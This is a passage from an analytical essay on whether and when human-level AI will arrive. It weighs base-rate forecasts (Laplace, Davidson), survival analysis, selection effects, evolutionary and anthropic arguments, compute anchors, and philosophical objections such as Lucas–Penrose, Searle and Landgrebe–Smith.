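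A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out any progress short of the goal. It would give 12% whether the best program of 2026 could barely play draughts or could do almost everything a person can. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the rule lowered the chance for the following year from 1/70 to 1/71 because human-level AI hadn't arrived. One commenter on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* similarly objects that the rule treats the years as independent, although better technology presumably makes success more likely over time.

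### Davidson's estimate

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to fix the rule. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He then imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much research people were doing, how much computing they used, and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036.

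Laplace's rule gave 20% when Davidson wrote. He rejected this because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and he replaced the initial 50% with a much smaller chance. If that chance is 1 in *N*, and *n* years have already failed, his basic model gives this probability of success in the next *m* years:

m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. After 70 failed years, the formula gives these results for the next ten:

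| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Davidson's best guess was 1 in 300, and he thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. He based this range on four reference classes:

- **Technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build.** He considered these the most informative and drew estimates from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50.
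- **Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** If he gave each of them a high chance, he would have to expect several to arrive every decade, so he set a limit of 1 in 100.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there have been two such changes in history, he set a limit of about 1 in 130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** About 1 in 170 of the unsolved ones is solved each year. He had the best data for this class but thought it the least relevant.

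He called all four arguments fairly weak. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains that he deliberately mixed classes that suggest high probabilities with classes that suggest low ones. This keeps him from choosing only the class that suits his opinion, but the final number still depends on how much weight he gives each class.

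He also tried counting attempts by effort instead of years. If each attempt is a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers have done, a fast-growing field makes many attempts in a year. This raised his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting increases in computing instead gave 15%. After combining these models and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1–18%.

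That estimate needs updating because some of the years it covered have passed. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8% would fall to 4.6%. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an even chance of a "first general AI system" by October 2032. The Metaculus criteria are easier to meet than Davidson's definition, but much of the difference between the two forecasts probably comes from what forecasters have seen AI systems do. Davidson intended his number as a starting point for people to adjust using such evidence. He also says his method is of little use when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is progressing, as we can with the number of transistors on a chip.

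A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls Davidson's model useless because AGI research never had a clear "first trial". It's true that nobody in 1956 made a single attempt that could have succeeded or failed. Davidson replies to a similar worry by comparing his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These give much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates are within a factor of two of his, because they don't fix the number of steps remaining.

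Davidson finds that past failure is weak evidence against AGI. Someone who thought in 1956 that the chance was 1 in 300 each year should lower it only to 1 in 370 after 70 years of failure. Past failure is also weak evidence that AGI is impossible. Someone who started with a 20% belief that it can't be done, and otherwise accepted the 1-in-300 estimate, should have raised that belief to only 23% by 2020. Anyone who thinks AGI is almost certainly impossible, or centuries away, needs a reason other than that researchers haven't built it yet.

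### Cases that haven't finished

Medical researchers have a better way to handle unfinished cases, called survival analysis. Some patients are still alive when a trial ends, so the analysis includes each patient in the count only for as long as doctors followed them. Leaving the survivors out would make the treatment look worse than it is, and counting them as cured would make it look better.

We can do the same with the nine capabilities in the table that began with a promise, measuring the years from promise to demonstration. Six have been demonstrated and three have not: the synthetic cell after 9 years, the simulated brain after 17 and the self-copying machine after about 78. At each demonstration, we multiply the share not yet demonstrated by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not succeed at that point.

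| Years since promise | Cases still in the count | Case demonstrated | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | Flight | 89% |
| 30 | 6 | Gold | 74% |
| 37 | 5 | Artificial heart | 59% |
| 40 | 4 | Chess | 44% |
| 60 | 3 | Artificial photosynthesis | 30% |
| 67 | 2 | Fusion | 15% |

For example, nine cases were in the count when flight succeeded, which left 8/9 unachieved. The cell and the brain then leave the count because we have observed them for less than 30 years. Six cases remain when gold, the next success, is achieved, so the share still unachieved falls to 8/9 × 5/6, or 74%.

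By this method, the median wait for a demonstration is 40 years. Practical use takes much longer. Only flight and chess have reached it since they were promised. If we allow about 20 years for flight and 45 for chess, an estimated 71% of cases are still waiting after 45 years. The median wait for practical use is unknown because fewer than half of the cases have reached it. Counting only flight and chess would wrongly suggest that every case gets there within 45 years.

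We can learn very little about AI's next ten years from survival analysis. AI research is about 70 years old, and only the self-copying machine has gone that long without a demonstration, so any estimate would rest on a single case. The method also can't distinguish a slow project from an impossible one, since it counts both as still open. It treats the open cases fairly, but nine cases are too few to support a probability for the tenth.

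### How people choose the cases

All of these calculations assume there is no selection effect, but people usually choose cases because of how they turned out.

Successes are easier to remember than failures, and easier to describe as copies of nature. Almost everyone knows that aeroplanes fly, as birds do, but few people have heard of the plutonium-powered heart. Many projects that end with little notice never had a public deadline.

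In a supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson gives ten examples of rapid progress, including antibiotics, nuclear power, electrification and the discovery of how DNA works. They took 78 years on average, but he picked them because they succeeded, and he also picked where each one starts and ends. His example for flight runs from 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969. If he had ended it with the Wrights' first flight, it would have taken three years. He acknowledges that he left out many failures, and he divided his cautious estimate by three to allow for them. He was right to lower the estimate, but he had no data from which to calculate by how much.

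Lists of bad forecasts have the opposite problem. In *We’re putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, Gelman published a request from fellow blogger Mark Palko for goals that proved much harder than people around 1970 had expected. Palko started with the war on cancer, fusion reactors, AI and artificial hearts, and readers added dozens more, from gene therapy to hypersonic passenger planes. This list can't show how often ambitious goals fail, because Palko didn't ask for successes. One reader objected that for every goal that went slower than expected, another went much faster, mostly in computing. Others pointed out that farmers had fed billions more people than pessimists thought possible.

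Readers also counted some open cases as failures, and those entries have since gone out of date. One reader complained that sickle cell disease still had no cure decades after doctors learned its genetic cause, but US regulators approved two gene therapies for it in December 2023. Another listed cheap solar power as a disappointment, but solar panels now produce some of the cheapest electricity in the world.

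Palko's explanation for the failures is more useful than the list. He thinks the rapid advances between 1945 and 1970 convinced people that a long period of progress had just begun, when it was nearly over. Victory over polio made cancer look beatable, and the quick progress from the atomic bomb to the nuclear submarine made fusion look close. These forecasters used the inductive form of the argument from nature.

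A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at the results. Davidson suggests listing technologies predicted between 1850 and 1920 that seemed ambitious or crazy at the time, then counting how many arrived, but he didn't do this himself. Such a list would still miss forecasts that nobody printed or kept, but it would select failures and successes by the same rule.

### Which cases resemble AI?

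Even a fair sample of past predictions would not settle which kind of case AI should be compared with. Supporters of the argument from nature usually class AI as a natural capability, for which flight and dialysis are good precedents. Palko classes it as a large research promise, for which fusion and the war on cancer are better ones. Other sceptics choose a harsher comparison, with sciences that made extraordinary claims for decades and never fulfilled them despite generous funding.

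That last class includes only sciences that have failed to deliver, so its success rate is zero by definition. Flight would have belonged to it until 1903, and putting AI in it only restates that AI hasn't succeeded yet. Likewise, a list of natural capabilities that technology has replicated includes only successes, so its success rate is 100% by definition.

Even if we accept the harsh class, it can't justify near-certainty of failure. If a coin that may be biased lands tails 20 times in a row, we should conclude that heads are rare, perhaps 1 toss in 20, but we have no evidence that they are as rare as 1 in 100,000. Likewise, seven decades of AI research without success can't show that the chance of success in the next decade is tiny. Laplace's rule, with each decade as one attempt, puts that chance at 1/9, or 11%.

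Of the three classes, large research promises are the most useful for predicting dates, because we can define the class without knowing the outcomes. It includes any project in which serious researchers publicly set out to achieve something ambitious. Natural capabilities are more useful for judging whether something is possible, since each already exists in nature, while many research goals have no existing example. AI belongs to both classes, so someone can reasonably be optimistic that it will arrive and still doubt any particular year.

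Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calls the choice of reference classes one of the most important parts of Davidson's model. The numbers above confirm this, since changing the first-year chance within the range he thought reasonable can change the probability for the next ten years about sixfold, while changing the unit of time hardly affects it.

### Is the disagreement about history?

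Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that choices like these are what people really disagree about. The two political scientists, both at Georgetown University, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. They think each side's position depends on its answers to three questions that technical knowledge can't settle:

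1. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it?
2. How far back should we look for trends, and how far ahead can we project them?
3. Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

A dispute between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis illustrates the third question. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but thinks new technologies replace old ones fast enough for overall progress to grow exponentially. Modis thinks overall progress will level off too. The same data can fit both views because the first half of an S-shaped curve looks much like exponential growth.

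Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden of argument. They say that anyone who believes AGI is near must also believe that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially.

The last requirement is too strong. Steady progress can also reach a fixed goal, and can reach it soon if the goal is near. The Wrights needed better wings and a way to control their machine, but they didn't need technology as a whole to accelerate. The first requirement depends on the definition of AGI. If we judge a machine by the work it does, as Chalmers does for the purposes of his argument, we can recognise success without deciding whether the machine understands anything.

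People can also test their views of history by checking the forecasts based on them. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the US figure was about 92%. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted from his law of acceleration that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Both forecasts failed, which is a reason to trust the theories behind them less.

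Technical evidence also seems to change people's minds. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date researchers gave for machines that can do every task moved thirteen years closer. This is more likely because they had seen ChatGPT and the systems that followed it than because their philosophy of history had changed that much in a year.

Fisher and Severini are right that technical expertise doesn't show which past cases AI resembles. Knowing how a neural network works doesn't help an engineer judge whether flight or fusion is the better precedent. They are also right to ask for historians and philosophers in the debate, since someone has to collect the failures missing from the record and check the dates.

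They add that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. This is another reason to distrust a simple base rate, because a confident forecast can attract the money and people a project needs. But the National Ignition Facility showed that belief and money don't guarantee that a project will meet its date.

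## Evolution as evidence that intelligence can be built

Besides comparing AI with other technologies, we can ask how hard it was for nature to produce intelligence. Human brains evolved through natural selection, in which random mutations spread if they help an organism reproduce. If a process with no foresight could produce intelligence, it seems that engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it too, and much faster.

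Moravec (1976) wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that if we find something in nature, designing something equally good can't be impossibly difficult. He expected AI to take about as long as other technological accomplishments and compared it to flight. He thought the main obstacle was that computers were about a million times too slow. He also suggested that machines might match people "perhaps by the next decade", a date that passed long ago, unlike those in his later books.

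*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to another of Moravec's papers, is filed under John McCarthy's initials. It expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, but says that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. It agrees with Moravec that human-level AI is possible but disagrees with him about what was missing.

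### From possible to not very hard

Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument as a second route to AI, alongside brain emulation. With a qualification he adds later, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something stops us from using that ability, there will be human-level AI before long.

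The first premise is enough for a weak conclusion, that human-level intelligence is possible. The second requires a much stronger claim, that intelligence is not very hard to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide it into three assumptions:

- Since evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is not very hard for evolution.
- If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
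- If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They are willing to grant the last assumption. The second depends on how good engineers are, which we can't learn from evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could rarely solve.

Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people. But nobody has yet built a living cell from non-living parts. Since engineers don't outdo evolution at everything, the case that they can build intelligence needs an argument that intelligence is more like supersonic flight than like a cell.

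### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

Shulman and Bostrom object mainly to the first assumption. In a thought experiment, two universes each have 10²² planets with life. In the crowded universe, intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 of these planets, which gives 10²¹ civilisations. In the empty universe, it evolves on 1 in 10²⁰, which gives 100.

In both the crowded universe and the empty one, every civilisation's biologists discover that intelligence evolved on their planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no biologists. We would make the same discovery in either universe, so we can't use it to work out which one we live in. This is an observation selection effect, which arises because only some places have anyone there to observe them.

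If we live in a nearly empty universe, where intelligence evolves on only about one in 10²⁰ planets, Earth's history is a poor guide to how hard intelligence is to evolve. Rerunning that history would almost certainly produce no intelligence. Chalmers mentions that an opponent could say evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom explain why we wouldn't notice if it had.

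The objection doesn't apply to most products of evolution. Suppose echolocation, the sonar of bats and dolphins, evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with civilisations, and we initially think the two figures equally likely. A civilisation could exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure.

### Two ways to count observers

Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers in some reference class. If the class is everyone in an evolved civilisation, every member finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever universe they are in. So if we started out thinking the two universes equally likely, we should still think so.

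Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should also favour theories on which more observers exist, other things equal. If civilisations are about the same size, the crowded universe has 10¹⁹ times as many observers as the empty one, so our existence multiplies the odds in its favour by 10¹⁹. Even someone who started out thinking the empty universe a trillion times more likely would end up thinking the crowded one ten million times more likely. In this example, SIA gives the same answer as picking a planet with life at random and finding intelligence there.

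SIA therefore answers the objection to the evolutionary argument, but the answer is suspect because SIA can outweigh almost any biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some philosophers accept these consequences. Everyone else has to look for evidence that would differ between the two universes.

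### Octopuses and crows

A civilisation's existence guarantees that intelligence evolved once on its planet, but not that anything similar evolved again. Convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve independently, is therefore evidence that an evolutionary step is not extremely hard.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus repeatedly examines a lobster in a corked fishbowl, goes back to its den, then returns and pulls out the cork. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec points out that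 birds do some of their most advanced learning with brain regions that mammals lack.

These cases make it unlikely that evolving a crow's intelligence from a worm's nervous system takes extraordinary luck. But such luck could still have been needed in three places.

If the evolution of intelligence required an unlikely step, that step could have come before octopuses and humans diverged. Neurons had already evolved by then, and their design may have been unusually easy to build on. Eyes, similarly, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

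Octopus and crow brains may also be a dead end. A crow's way of solving problems, like a chess program's, may be hard to extend to other work.

Finally, the hard part may be the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, notes that people who estimate the number of alien civilisations often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off, even on planets where complex brains are common. We have only one example on Earth, but that is weak evidence that the step is hard. The first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so by taking over their habitats or wiping them out, as humans may have done to other human species.

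### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is a second source of evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. If intelligence were very easy to evolve, it would probably have appeared much earlier.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is very hard to evolve. The typical time it takes could be anything from a tiny fraction of the Earth's lifetime to trillions of times that lifetime. We can rule out very short times because we evolved late in the Earth's habitable lifetime. It would be a coincidence if the typical time were close to that habitable lifetime, since biology and the Sun's fuel supply seem unrelated. The typical time is therefore probably far longer, and we are one of the rare early successes.

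In the model that Carter and the economist Robin Hanson developed, evolution has to get through several hard steps in order. A step is hard if it would typically take longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson compares this to having an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, because anyone who spent too long on one lock would have run out of time.

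The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. Among planets that produce intelligence within 5.6 billion years, the share that do so within 4.5 billion is therefore:

(4.5 ÷ 5.6)ⁿ

| Number of hard steps | Share that finish as early as we did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 14 | 5% |
| 20 | 1% |

Shulman concludes that there were probably no more than seven hard steps. This limit is not strict, since with seven steps about one planet in five would finish as early as we did. But the model rules out hundreds of hard steps.

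Under the model, several hard steps are also unlikely to have come close together. If there were seven hard steps and the last produced humans, there is less than a 1% chance that another fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This matters for AI because engineers already have computers, so they can skip the early steps of evolving cells and bodies.

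However, we can't infer how hard each step was from the number of hard steps. A step with odds of 1 in 10²⁰ fits the timing as well as one with odds of 1 in 10, so we could still be living in the empty universe.

In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright, a team of geoscientists and astrophysicists, argued in *Science Advances* that there may have been no hard steps. They think evolution had to wait for the environment to change. Animals like us need plenty of oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere lacked it for most of Earth's history. On this view, the time intelligence takes to evolve depends on the planet's slow development, so Carter was wrong to treat it as unrelated to how long the planet stays habitable.

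The team also explains why some steps seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or the first lineage to take it may have prevented others from doing so. If the team is right, Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is rare is much weaker. But this doesn't show that intelligence is common, because its evolution can depend on luck even on a planet with the right conditions.

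### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Even if evolving intelligence took no special luck, we would still want to know how much work it took. Cotra's 2020 report, which relies mainly on the computation of a single brain, also estimates the computation done by every nervous system in our evolutionary past. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her reasoning. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, with a nervous system that did 10,000 operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Nervous systems have existed for about a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is:

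10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

She used this as a soft upper limit on the computing needed to create transformative AI and gave it a 10% weight in her forecast.

Shulman and Bostrom started from insects instead. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating each neuron takes from about one operation per second to ten billion, depending on the level of detail. Simulating all of them over a billion years would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom report that a computer would need to run at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in one year, but their inputs give 10³⁴ for the lower figure.

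Critics point out that these estimates cover brains but not the environment they evolved in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several attempts to correct this. Sempere suggested using the game Minecraft as a simple environment, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Running it for a billion years would add about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a negligible amount. But that figure is for a single game, which couldn't hold 10²¹ animals. Giving each animal its own game would raise the total to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations, nearly all of them for the environment.

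A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* replies that simulating the environment could take much less computation, because an AI might only need to play fairly simple games for a very long time. Nobody knows whether simple games would be enough. At the other extreme, a blogger estimated that simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom would take 10⁶⁰ operations, but it is hard to see why intelligence would require that much detail.

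Ege Erdil, a forecaster, based his estimate on energy rather than a count of neurons. He started from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. He then reduced the result to account for the inefficiency of real organisms and for energy that evolution didn't use, which gave a limit of 10⁴⁵ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the energy that a human body uses for computation, and lowered the limit to about 2 × 10⁴⁰. The brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, and using this efficiency in Erdil's calculation still gives more than 10⁴⁴, so their figure must also depend on other assumptions.

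Erdil also estimated that the observation selection effect could add up to six orders of magnitude. He thought no correction might be needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, because the hard steps would typically be hundreds of millions of years apart. But this argument holds only if the appearance of human intelligence was not itself a hard step.

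### How much could engineers save?

Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. A larger brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often worked against it. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, make the tests gradually harder, and stop testing designs that clearly don't work.

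Shulman and Bostrom think this would save many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. The table applies different savings to Cotra's estimate, assuming a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips running at 40% of peak speed.

| Savings in orders of magnitude | Operations left | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴¹ | 35 trillion years |
| 5 | 10³⁶ | 350 million years |
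| 10 | 10³¹ | 3,500 years |
| 15 | 10²⁶ | 13 days |
| 25 | 10¹⁶ | 0.0001 seconds |

The last row is absurd, since people have had far more computing than that for decades without producing human-level AI. But the amounts in the rows above it range from unattainable to easy to obtain, so the estimate can't be used to predict a date unless someone finds a way to measure the savings. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for artificial evolution to succeed. They thought it was easier to defend the more general argument that intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce if evolution found it.

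### Training and natural selection

Developers train today's leading AI systems mainly by gradient descent, which calculates how changing each connection in a neural network would affect its errors and then adjusts billions of connections at once. Natural selection has no such calculation. Mutations are random, and the only feedback is how many offspring survive.

Natural selection acts on genes, which influence how a brain grows and learns, whereas training directly sets the strengths of a neural network's connections. An animal's genes don't carry what it has learned to its offspring, but a developer can copy a trained network exactly. Training therefore resembles evolution in some ways and a lifetime of learning in others. In *The Selfish Machine*, which discusses whether AI systems will develop a drive for self-preservation, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolutionary processes can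 be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The same differences matter when we use evolution to judge how hard AI is to build.

If training is a poor match for evolution, the weak conclusion still holds, because human intelligence exists and came from a process without foresight. Cotra's upper limit is less certain. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, it assumes that the designs and training methods people invent are at least as efficient as natural selection. That is plausible for adjusting connections, since gradient descent gets far more information from each attempt, but less clear for choosing the network's design.

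Jennifer Lin, one of the critics they discuss, argues that evolution searched a much wider range of designs than AI researchers had tried by 2020, including brains whose structure changes during life. If intelligence depends on a design that nobody has tried, more training won't produce it. Marius Hobbhahn draws a more optimistic conclusion from the mismatch. He thinks evolutionary search is so inefficient that Cotra should have given her evolution-based estimate a weight of 3% instead of 10%, which would have moved her forecast to an earlier date.

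The mismatch could therefore make AI easier or harder to build than the evolutionary estimate suggests. Anyone who takes the mismatch seriously should judge the difficulty mostly by what trained networks have learned to do, since that is direct evidence about the method developers use.

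## Arguments that the human mind is different

The history of flight, fusion and artificial organs is weak evidence about AI if the mind differs from all of them in some way that matters. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that it does. Some think computers can never do everything that people do. Others accept that computers might, but deny that they would be conscious, or object only to current methods. If human-level AI means a machine that can do human intellectual work, showing that it is impossible would require an argument about what every possible machine can do.

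### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It applies to any system that covers ordinary arithmetic, has rules a computer could follow, and is consistent, meaning that it never yields both a statement and its opposite. For any such system, there is a true statement about numbers, usually called G, that nobody can derive within it. In effect, G is the claim that G can't be derived within the system.

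The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds therefore can't be machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay on a philosophy blog, still counts it among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer. The argument runs:

1. Suppose some program can produce every arithmetical statement that a human mathematician can prove, and no others.
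2. The program is equivalent to a formal system, so if it is consistent, it can't produce its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the program can't, which contradicts step 1.

The argument depends on step 3. Gödel showed that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a program can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the program is consistent. That may be easy with a short list of axioms, but a program that could do everything a mathematician does would be enormous, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it contained a contradiction. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so a mathematician who was a consistent machine couldn't prove that she was consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960,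 before Lucas's paper appeared in print.

Lucas also assumed that human reasoning is consistent, and the history of mathematics gives some reason to doubt it. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a system for arithmetic that he believed was sound. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that it led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that people drop a contradiction when they find one, whereas a merely inconsistent machine would not. But a programmer can make a machine drop contradictions too. Turing had already said in 1947 that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it can't also be intelligent.

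Penrose tried to avoid the problem by considering only the beliefs that mathematicians regard as beyond doubt. In a 1995 review, Chalmers replied that the trouble comes from assuming that we *know* our own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it's hard to see what work a computer couldn't do. A program can print any finite collection of proofs, including every proof that human mathematicians will ever publish. The supposed difference would appear only over an infinite list of statements, which no person could finish either.

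Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, explains that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not the kind an ordinary computer can perform. Penrose looks for the source of this difference in quantum physics inside neurons, and does not claim that the mind is supernatural. However, nobody has shown that the brain uses any physical process that a computer can't simulate.

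### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

The American philosopher John Searle published his best-known argument in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rulebook to choose which symbols to send back, and the replies are so good that the people outside think they come from a native speaker. Searle says he would still understand no Chinese, although he would be doing what a computer does when it runs a program. He concludes that a program isn't enough to produce a mind, because a program handles symbols only by their shape, while a mind's thoughts have meaning.

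The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole room, including the rulebook and his notes, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Critics say there would then be two minds in his head, and Searle would be reporting on the one that doesn't understand Chinese.

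Our intuitions about Searle's Chinese room are weak evidence, because no such room could work at a human pace. A large language model does roughly a trillion arithmetic operations to produce a word, which would take Searle about 30,000 years at one operation per second.

Human-level AI doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's. He also didn't rule out artificial minds. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) quotes his remark that our bodies and brains are machines. Searle thought that brains produce minds through their biology, and that another machine with the same causal powers could do so too.

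The neuroscientist Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, defends a version of this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He doubts that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. A program can be moved from one computer to another, but what a neuron does can't be cleanly separated from how it keeps itself alive, and much of the brain's activity predicts and regulates the state of the body. Seth thinks that feelings, and perhaps all consciousness, arise from this regulation, so that only something alive, or very like it, could be conscious. He accepts, however, that machines can be intelligent without being conscious.

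Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. However, a simulated pocket calculator gives 56 for 7 × 8, which is as good as the answer from a real one. A simulation can provide the information we want from a calculation, but not the water we get from a storm. Rapaport makes the same point about thinking when he writes that an emulation of an information process can be "the real thing".

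A simulated storm produces no rain, a simulated heart pumps no blood, and a simulated fusion plant generates no power, but a simulated calculation is still a calculation. Intelligence resembles the calculation, at least if we judge it by the work it does. A client can sign a contract, and a mathematician can check a proof, without knowing what kind of thing wrote it. *Philosophy of AI* likewise describes the aim of AI research as the creation of intelligent *behaviour* by computing machines.

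A simulated brain might or might not be conscious. If consciousness depends on how a system handles information, the simulation would have it. If Seth is right, the simulation would not be conscious, just as a simulated storm is not wet. The answer matters a great deal for how we should treat such machines, but it affects what they can do only if some intellectual work requires consciousness. In that case, we should eventually find a task at which unconscious machines keep failing.

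### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, say that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, and that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of even a crow. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
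2. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean, roughly, a system whose behaviour depends on its long history and doesn't settle into stable averages, so that past data are a poor guide to its future behaviour. Turbulent fluids are among their simplest examples. They expect readers to compare them with earlier sceptics of technology, and reply that Dreyfus was right all along and that their own arguments are better than his because they are mathematical.

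Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, rejects the first premise. He distinguishes simulating a system (producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method) from emulating it (also following the same steps). This is close to the distinction between functional and mechanism replication. Most AI researchers want only to replicate the function. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

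The second premise is also doubtful. A weather model can produce realistic weather for as long as we run it, even though it can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year. An artificial mind likewise wouldn't have to predict what any particular person will say. Rapaport notes that there is no generic brain to copy and that human abilities vary widely, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Evolution produced brains without modelling anything, so making a complex system can't require a mathematical model. Engineers who train a neural network also don't predict what it will do.

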